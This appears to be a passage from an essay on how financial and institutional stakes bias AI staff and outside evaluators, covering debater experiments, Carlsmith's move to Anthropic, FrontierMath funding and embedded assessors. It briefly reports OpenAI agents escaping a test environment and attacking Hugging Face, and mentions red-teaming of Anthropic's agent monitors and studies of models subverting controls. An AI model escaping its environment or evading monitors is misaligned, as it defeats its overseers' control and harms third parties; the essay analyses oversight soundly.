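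A gap of seven points is fairly small. If it is centred on 50%, one side gives a statement a 53.5% chance of being true and the other gives it 46.5%, as though each had seen evidence for its own side with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. These debaters had spent 15 minutes on a side they would soon abandon. An employee who defends a company for years might change more, but nobody can calculate from this experiment how much more.

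A larger payment doesn't necessarily cause more bias. In 1959 Leon Festinger and a colleague paid people to tell others that a boring task had been enjoyable. According to a summary by Schwardmann and colleagues, people who got $20 later rated the task 0.4 points higher than unpaid people did, on a scale from −5 to 5, while people who got $1 rated it 1.8 points higher than the unpaid group. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough to justify the lie, while those who got $1 had to convince themselves that it was partly true. The study was small and relied on self-reported feelings. Still, someone on a modest salary at a safety charity shouldn't assume they are less prone to bias than someone with millions in shares.

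### Does a suspicious cause discredit a belief?

People can commit the genetic fallacy about their own beliefs too. Philosophers have asked whether people gain a reason to give up a belief when they learn that something irrelevant caused it.

Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubted that such a discovery has much force by itself. Accidents affect what everyone believes. A student who wandered into the wrong lecture might see a proof there and accept the theorem. She would not have believed it if she had found the right room, but that doesn't weaken the proof. In White's view, the more serious threats to a belief are familiar ones, such as evidence that the person formed it in an unreliable way.

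Katia Vavova argued more specifically in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. Being unable to prove one's own reliability from scratch is not enough, because almost no belief would survive that standard. So Vavova thinks the answer depends on what else the person learns from the discovery, whereas White mostly answers no.

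The debaters meet Vavova's condition. A debater who reads the study learns that people in her position overrate convenient facts, whichever side they are on, and she doesn't have to settle any question about European migration to learn this. White could agree that she should adjust, since she now has evidence that her method was unreliable. But she should move back only a few points, not switch sides, because the random draw will have pushed some debaters towards the truth.

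An employee's case is more complicated because a job brings information as well as a stake. The researcher who came to trust her company's safety plans may have seen tests that outsiders can't see. She might still distrust the plans if she hadn't joined, but that could be because she would know less about them.

### Why staff tend to agree with their employer

People who work at an AI company may approve of it because they already did when they applied (selection) or because working there changed their minds (influence). You can't tell which from a single survey of staff. Suppose 40% of AI researchers think a certain company does more good than harm, but 80% of its own staff think so. The table shows three ways this could happen if the company hired 150 people.

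| What happened | Approved when hired | Approve now |
|---|---|---|
| People who approved were keener to join | 120 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
| Working there changed people's minds | 60 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
| Most of the doubters left | 60 of 150 | 60 of 75 |

People changed their minds only in the second case. To identify it, someone would have to survey the same people when they applied, after a year or two, and after they left. Following applicants who narrowly missed an offer would also help, since they probably started with similar views and skills. If the people hired moved towards the company's opinion and the others didn't, joining probably caused the change.

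Even this would not show that the stake caused the change, because the new staff would also have learned things. Researchers would have to compare people with the same access but different stakes, such as staff with large and small shareholdings who do similar work. Nobody seems to have published a study of AI staff that does either.

The same problem arises when staff hold views that go against their employer's interests. Samuel Marks has remarked that senior people at Anthropic worry more about AI. This could be because they know more, because worried people stay longer, or because worried people founded the company and hired their friends.

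People who leave also acquire a stake. When Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares, he gained a reason to believe the sacrifice was worthwhile. His worries may well have come first, since they explain why he left, but this bias could affect any view he forms after leaving. Kokotajlo is in a similar position, because he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement.

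### Carlsmith's account of joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, in 2019 and published several reports on AI risk there. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. His essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is unusually explicit about what he believed when he started.

He thought the technology had a double-digit percent chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in human extinction. He still thought the company probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be.

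Carlsmith expected the job to put pressure on his views. He worried about spending his days among people with similar opinions, about owning shares, and about informal limits on what he could say in public. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, to arrange his finances so that he could leave, and to treat being unable to write freely as a strong reason to go. He did not promise never to move towards his colleagues' opinions, because he might find that they were right. That seems sensible, since such a promise would also commit him to resisting good evidence.

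His earlier writing makes some of his beliefs easier to check than others. He published his estimates of AI risk years before he took the job, so readers could see whether they fell afterwards. But he gave his favourable judgement of Anthropic in the essay, after he had decided to join, so the timing can't rule out influence from the offer. Selection would explain the judgement equally well, because people tend to join organisations they already think well of.

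In the comments, a reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would accept them for now and keep reconsidering. He wanted to be able to donate more, and also mentioned his own security and his family. Few people are so open about wanting money, and his openness lets readers see which conclusions the shares give him a reason to favor.

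Another Anthropic employee wrote that he didn't notice his shares affecting him when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions. Suppose unbiased employees would report noticing nothing 95% of the time, and biased ones 80% of the time. An unbiased employee would then be only about 1.2 times as likely as a biased one to make this report. He accepted that outsiders had little reason to believe him, but thought his friends, his status and his wish not to hurt people's feelings affected him far more than his shares did. He could be right, since the debaters came to favour their own side without any shares to influence them.

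He had also pledged half his shares to charity. A pledge like this reduces the personal gain but leaves a stake, because a donor who cares about a cause wants the gift to be worth as much as possible.

### Changes of mind you can see coming

Two years before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote an essay about people who become more worried about AI every time a better model appears. He argued that if they already expected the better model, much of the worry should have come earlier.

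The underlying rule is that a person's present belief should equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing new evidence, with each one weighted by its probability. In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their belief today should be:

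0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If someone says 10% today but expects a different average, they are ignoring something they already expect to learn. The rule also limits how likely a belief is to rise. Someone at 5% shouldn't think it more than 50% likely that they will ever reach 10%, since a 50% chance of holding a 10% estimate already contributes 5% to the average.

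Carlsmith used his own record as an example. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that suitably advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied a risk of only about 8% if the AI was built. When he imagined facing such machines, he realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk warranted, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

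You can reasonably predict the direction in which your view will probably change. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election will probably be slightly surer after reading the newspaper, but the small chance of a large fall in confidence balances the likely small rise. A predictable change is a problem only if you expect your confidence to rise or fall on average.

Someone who expects their view to change should change it now if the cause would be evidence, and otherwise distrust the change when it comes. Carlsmith's example is someone with a fear of flying who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane. They have no reason to raise their estimate beforehand, because they won't learn anything new about the aircraft by boarding it.

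Joining a company can change your mind through both persuasion and incentive. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's safety plan is adequate, and expects that after a year of working there her estimate will be 40% on average. She also thinks that an outsider who saw the same internal documents, but had no job or shares at the company, would average 25%. She should move to 25% today. If she later finds herself at 40% and has learned only what she expected to learn, she should attribute the other 15 points to her job and shares.

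This method depends on her ability to predict her future views, and most people have no well-defined expectations about what they will think in a year. Carlsmith warns against using the rule to defend an old estimate. If the estimate was wrong, it is better to say so and correct it than to move slowly to look consistent.

### Five questions to ask about a change of view

Suppose an engineer put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% before joining an AI company and puts it at 10% two years later. She has good reason to want the lower figure to be right. The following questions can't prove that it is, but each might reveal a problem.

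**Did the view change before or after the stake arose?** If she was already at 10% a year before she thought of applying, the job can't explain that estimate. But a stake often begins before the contract, for example when someone starts hoping for an offer. A later change isn't necessarily bias, because the job may have given her new evidence. To check the timing, she needs something she wrote at the time, because people can misremember what they used to think.

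**Would the same argument have persuaded you if the stake were reversed?** She can imagine that a rival published her employer's safety report, word for word, and ask whether she would have found it reassuring. But her bias may also affect how she imagines her reaction. Writing down the best objections to her new view is probably more useful, since listing weaknesses helped the business students when a warning did not. Someone with the opposite stake can then point out what she missed.

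**Can you name the premise that changed?** Suppose her original 30% came from a 60% chance that AI systems would develop dangerous aims and a 50% chance that nobody would stop them if they did. New research has persuaded her to lower the first figure to 40%. Multiplying 40% by 50% gives 20%, so the research explains only half of the fall to 10%. This test is limited because, as Kunda described, a person who wants a conclusion can usually find a premise to support it. But once the engineer has named a premise, other people can check it, and she can check whether it explains the whole change.

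**Did you write down beforehand what would change your mind?** If she wrote that a particular test result would reassure her, and then that result came in, her job is less likely to explain her change of mind. Such lists can't cover everything, and even honest people may be unable to write a precise one. A comment under Carlsmith's essay quotes Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, on when an AI company should stop. He said he would want no part in building a system that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve, and he couldn't "draw a line in the sand" at any test score. His answer may be realistic, but it leaves room for commercial pressure to affect the decision.

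**Would you bet on it?** An offer to bet makes people choose a number and think about being wrong. It shows whether they believe what they say, but not whether they have good reasons to. When Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50, the debaters' bias about the facts didn't shrink. Their answers gave them about a 65% chance of winning the prize, compared with 69% for the adjudicators, who had no side to defend. Bets also work badly for catastrophes, since nobody could collect the winnings. The engineer could still bet on a question that will be settled soon, such as whether her company's next model will pass a safety test run by outsiders. She should take account of her shares, because someone who would lose money if the model failed might bet on failure just to insure herself.

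A person can pass all five tests and still be biased, because the answers mostly come from that person's own judgment. If doubt remains, the engineer can estimate how much of the change to reverse. Her move from 30% to 10% multiplied her odds by about 0.26. If the job would have halved her odds whatever the evidence, she should double them, which raises her estimate from 10% to 18%. If the job had only as much effect as 15 minutes of preparation had on the debaters, the corrected estimate is 11%. She can't know which estimate is more accurate, but she can check whether the difference would change her decision. If she would resign at 15% but not at 11%, she has a strong reason to ask people without her stake to examine the premise that changed her mind.

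## Outside checks and the checker's own ties

A third-party result, meaning one from someone other than the developer, should usually change a belief more than the developer's own result does, because an outsider gains less from a flattering answer and may notice what the staff have missed. In March 2026, for example, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first time an evaluator had worked inside a leading AI company to assess its internal systems.

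Outside results are scarce, since nearly all published AI scores come from a single party. Outside evaluators also tend to need something from the company they are checking, such as a fee, access to unreleased models, permission to publish or an invitation to come back. Some may own its shares.

### Why ties weaken good news most

Suppose an evaluator's tests catch 80% of serious faults and never raise a false alarm. A sound model always gets an all-clear and a faulty one gets it 20% of the time, so an all-clear has a likelihood ratio of 5. Now suppose the evaluator hopes to be invited back, and softens one in four of its bad findings until they read like an all-clear. A faulty model then gets an all-clear 40% of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.5. After an all-clear, a reader who was 50% confident that the model was sound should be 71% confident instead of 83%.

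An evaluator that could lose its access by reporting a fault has good reason to be sure of the fault first, so its criticism deserves full weight. Readers should therefore discount such an evaluator's praise more than its criticism, unless it gains in some other way from alarm.

Refusing the company's money removes only one of these ties. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it access and tokens (credit for running their models), according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could easily survive without any one company's fee, but it would have much less to report without access.

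A company that controls an evaluator's access can also shape the result without requesting any edits, because it decides which questions the evaluator can answer. Controlling when the report is published has a similar effect. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so a company that delays an unfavorable report may be able to say it describes an old model.

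An outside reviewer's independent conclusion may still rest on the company's word. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR reached its own judgement, but a reader who doubted the employees had reason to doubt the parts of the review that relied on them.

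### Two results that count as one

Suppose a check supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, a ratio of 4. If two checks make their errors independently, both will support a true claim 64% of the time and a false one 4% of the time, so their combined ratio is 16 (4 × 4). But if the second evaluator uses the same data and makes the same errors as the first, its answer will always match the first one, and the combined ratio will still be 4.

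Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes. If c is the chance that the second check simply repeats the first one's answer, the ratio for two favourable results is:

4 × (0.8 + 0.2c) / (0.2 + 0.8c)

| Chance that the second check repeats the first | Ratio of the two together | New belief, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80% |
| 25% | 8.5 | 68% |
| 50% | 6 | 60% |
| 75% | 4.75 | 54% |
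| 100% | 4 | 50% |

Even a one-in-four chance of repetition nearly halves the ratio. Adding evaluators doesn't help if they all share the fault, so ten reports based on one flawed dataset still have a combined ratio of 4.

Evaluators and AI companies' staff can make the same mistakes even if they don't share data. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) repeat another team's warning about "cultural or social entanglement" between them. People in the two groups often know each other and think alike about risk, so they may overlook the same faults.

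METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure relies on Anthropic's own capabilities index, as The Indian Express reported, so the two share data. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This agreement should add little to a reader's confidence, because a flaw in the index that inflated the recent scores would have misled both of them.

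METR's access also revealed a difference in stated certainty that didn't depend on the index. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". Only someone who had read both versions could tell the public how much doubt the public version had left out.

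### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI gathered them from more than 60 mathematicians and announced the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models could solve fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The result impressed people partly because someone other than OpenAI seemed to have set the test.

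That same day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. In January 2025 a contractor on the project wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about that support. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them and their solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted it had been a mistake not to be more open. He said Epoch's contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

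Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The hidden tie still mattered because readers thought the test was independent of OpenAI, when OpenAI had paid for it and held most of the answers. Suppose a model with real mathematical ability would score this well 80% of the time, and one without it 5% of the time. The score is then 16 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it. If access to the answers raises the 5% to 20%, the score is only 4 times as likely. Readers who didn't know about the access couldn't make this correction.

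The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it. This doesn't refute OpenAI's higher score from December, because the two scores measured different things. Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems, OpenAI may have given the model more computing time, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested. Epoch's score was the better guide to what customers were getting.

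Epoch has since explained which problems OpenAI owns, and it withholds the solutions to some of them from the company. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions its maker had seen, readers would have grounds to suspect that it was trained on those solutions. Epoch also took OpenAI's money for a harder set of problems in 2025, but it disclosed the funding, so readers can allow for the remaining conflict of interest.

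### What British testers confirmed about Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Within days, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results.

On the institute's hardest class of hacking exercises, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, a task the institute thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

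The institute had designed these tests itself, so they were unlikely to repeat any error in Anthropic's work. They are good evidence that Mythos was much better at attacking computers than earlier models. But the institute did not check the thousands of flaws, so the British government had not confirmed Anthropic's most famous claim. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute said it could not be sure that Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

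Anthropic does not pay the institute, but the institute needs companies' cooperation to test models early and belongs to a government that wants those companies to invest. These ties might encourage it to be polite, but they would not easily explain why it reported that a company's product was unusually good at breaking into networks. A wish to show that its own work was necessary could explain that.

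Readers had to rely on Anthropic for evidence of the thousands of flaws. The company had hired security experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. A random sample of that size would give the rate of agreement to within about four or five percentage points, which weakens critics' complaint that 198 reviews could not support a claim about thousands. Whether the sample was random matters more, and Anthropic chose which reports were reviewed.

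Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a better objection, that Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate. A tool that finds 1,000 real flaws is much less useful if it also reports 50,000 imaginary ones.

Anthropic withheld most of the details because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it had those reports in April. Repairs provide a better check as software makers release them. Mozilla, for example, said that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla was working with Anthropic at the time, but Firefox's code is public, so its competitors can look at the repairs.

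### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved.

OpenAI decided what the investigators could see. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

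These limits affect some conclusions more than others. Records of the agents' actions and messages can show much of what the agents did, but it is harder to establish why, because the obvious way to test an explanation is to rerun the same model under different conditions, and the investigators couldn't do that. They also couldn't easily tell whether OpenAI had missed other incidents.

On 28 July METR had published an outline of the questions that such an investigation should answer and the access it might require. Readers can therefore compare what METR wanted in general with what it got from OpenAI. An evaluator that writes down its requirements only afterwards may be tempted to fit them to what it received.

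METR's and Redwood's accounts and OpenAI's report all depend on records that OpenAI holds, so they should not count as three separate checks. If those records were incomplete, all three would probably have the same gap. Hugging Face's records of the intrusion would be more independent, but they could cover only what reached its systems.

Courts can compel a company to hand over evidence that an invited outside checker can only request. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation doesn't establish the number, because it comes from an elected official who benefits from looking tough on a powerful company. But the lawsuit may force OpenAI to produce documents about the other 79 incidents, which six days of work on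 one incident could not do.

### Standards for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has tried to limit these problems by publishing a shared standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and transparency. An evaluator can cite the standard when it refuses a bad contract, so that it doesn't seem difficult.

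AEF-1 is voluntary, and the organisations behind it would themselves be subject to it. It also can't stop a company from hiring a less demanding evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a separate open letter from evaluators argued that evaluators working inside an AI company should have no other significant business with it. This is a sensible rule, though it would also exclude the large consultancies that compete with small non-profits for the work.

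*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, goes further. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an auditor had to take on trust:

- **AAL-1** is the best that existed when the paper came out. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses particular systems.
- **AAL-2** involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
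- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving it about anything important.

The scale is most useful as a warning that even a good audit today cannot rule out serious deception by the company. Readers should not trust such an audit as much as they would trust one at AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose their financial relationships, so readers could look up conflicts of interest. Anyone moving between auditing and a company, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a separate body would audit the auditors.

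A register would have prevented the surprise over FrontierMath. But it would not have given Epoch another source of money, and it can't easily record friendships or the hope of being invited back. The paper therefore also calls for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Charnock and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, but their support is not fully independent, because four of their eight authors also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Readers should judge the proposals by their arguments and not count the two papers as separate endorsements.

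### Are the promised evaluators in place?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman also promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". By the end of November Anthropic had largely kept its promise, while OpenAI had agreed to narrower pilots.

Anthropic's main arrangement began in October, when six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

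Boero (2026) said in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators. This claim seems fair for METR's conclusions, but some of the evidence may still be missing.

METR's November report on the pace of research does not test the October terms, because METR wrote it under an agreement that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying the work was separate from the embedded evaluators. He accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check, but argued that the missing details would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, though a company that mainly wanted to keep secrets from its competitors would say the same. METR's first report under the October terms will be more revealing.

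Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR or closer ties to the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. So "independently evaluated" could describe quite different arrangements at the same company.

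Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays its fee directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture could meet that condition and still have a commercial reason not to embarrass Anthropic.

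OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and company | What it is there to do | What could weaken its results |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices, with access close to an employee's | Some redactions, and METR's wish to keep its access |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Work inside the company as an embedded evaluator | Anthropic pays it and is its business partner |
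| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Investigate for four months whether models try to undermine safeguards | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to and may have evidence removed |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later test its monitoring | The first assessment covers only one training run |
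| Transluce at OpenAI | Review internal alignment tests on site for six weeks | A short visit with a narrow subject |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of OpenAI's arrangements. Six Apollo researchers will examine agreed questions about whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

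Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it could also keep an uncomfortable truth out of the report. Apollo may at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Such a refusal is more informative than silence, because readers know OpenAI was asked.

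Several researchers think these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group that is not among the four, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to talk to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

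Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reached a similar view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet the September pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If so, Goodfire is probably not desperate to please OpenAI, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

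OpenAI's pilots should still teach outsiders something, and the access seems much better than what METR had in August. But the term "embedded assessors" does not necessarily mean that outsiders can move freely around OpenAI and ask questions.

### The objection that companies still set the terms

Kalkar and colleagues object to the whole arrangement because the companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. They argue that if this becomes normal, evaluation will serve the companies' purposes even when it is formally independent. They also think evaluation concentrates too much on catastrophes and too little on the everyday harms that matter to the businesses and people using AI.

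Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss inspectors it dislikes, whereas Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could presumably end it.

Legislators have begun to reduce this discretion, though slowly. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of them. But developers must hire their own auditors, so they may still be able to look for lenient ones. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for official recognition, but it does not require developers to use them.

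Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the payer from the evaluator and having a neutral authority settle disputes over access. Evaluators would write down their questions and methods before starting. They could also publish a finding of insufficient evidence, so that companies could not present a refusal of access as evidence of safety. Several of these authors work for organisations that could gain from such a system, but the weakness they describe in voluntary evaluation is plain from the published contracts.

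Charnock and colleagues answer part of the objection while keeping evaluators inside the companies. They recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, and the same access for evaluators as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers have. A company that refused a request would have to give the evaluator its reasons, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. This would make obstruction easier to notice. But unless a government can act on the evaluators' reports, the company could still choose to obstruct them and accept the embarrassment.

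### Checks by rivals

A competitor has little reason to hide a developer's faults and may have the skill to find them. Suppose a rival reports a serious fault 90% of the time when there is one, and 50% of the time when there isn't, because it exaggerates trivial problems. Its criticism then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 (0.9/0.5) in favour of a serious fault. A report that it found nothing serious has a ratio of 5 (0.5/0.1) in favour of the model, because the rival had an incentive to report a fault.

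The developer might also give an all-clear, which it would do 95% of the time if the model were sound and 60% of the time if it weren't. That alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the two parties' errors are independent, their agreement has a ratio of nearly 8. Agreement between parties with opposing interests can therefore be stronger evidence than agreement between parties with the same financial stake.

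In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were, overall, at least as well aligned as its own models. It also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. The praise deserves more weight than the criticism, since Anthropic would rather customers believe its own models are safer. The criticism could still be right, and others can check it by repeating the tests.

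Even so, neither company was a completely hostile examiner. Each knew that the other was testing its models and could retaliate against unfair treatment, and both wanted the public to think that AI companies could test for safety. Their staff also share many ideas about which dangers matter. No company wants a competitor reading its plans, so a rival will seldom get the access that METR has at Anthropic and will mostly check products already on sale.

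Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about making it an evaluator. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it has good reason to be strict about agents that escape control. It also distributes open models that compete with Claude, so commercial interest would not explain a good report on Anthropic's safeguards.

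## Recording evidence and conflicts of interest together

Accenture could disclose in one sentence that Anthropic is its business partner and pays it a fee, but readers would still have to work out how far to discount Accenture's findings. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Experiments suggest, however, that people often use the disclosed information badly.

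### Advisers who exaggerated more after a disclosure

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how disclosure affects both the person giving advice and the person receiving it. They divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers examined each jar closely and sent an estimator a suggested value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group, a note in bold type under the suggestion disclosed this incentive. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, his doctoral thesis of the same name, gives the averages:

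| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no disclosure | Adviser gains from high guesses, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

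Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $3.32 more than they privately believed. When a note disclosed their incentive, the gap was $7.10. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Estimators moved further from the advice after a disclosure, but not far enough to offset the higher suggestions. Suggestions rose by $4, while the average gap between suggestion and guess grew by less than $2.50, and that growth could have been due to chance.

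The harm to estimators is less certain than the change in the advice. The fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). The students also tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied more and were further off.

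Cain's thesis describes a second study that avoided this problem. In it, 261 people worked in fixed pairs to estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, and advisers copied the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Disclosure made almost no difference among advisers who gained from accuracy.

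*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) developed this work further. FORRT's atlas of replications has a page on the paper, under the same title, that lists one direct replication, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and records it as successful. Sah again found that advisers exaggerated more after a disclosure, but she found little or no effect on the people they advised. The finding about advisers is therefore more secure than the claim that disclosure leaves readers worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore did not think disclosure always leaves readers worse off, according to passages from the 2005 article quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*

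The effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with a reputation to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more sceptical of the encouraging results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers of an AI company's reports seldom have such a clear sign, because its staff may sincerely believe a flattering result.

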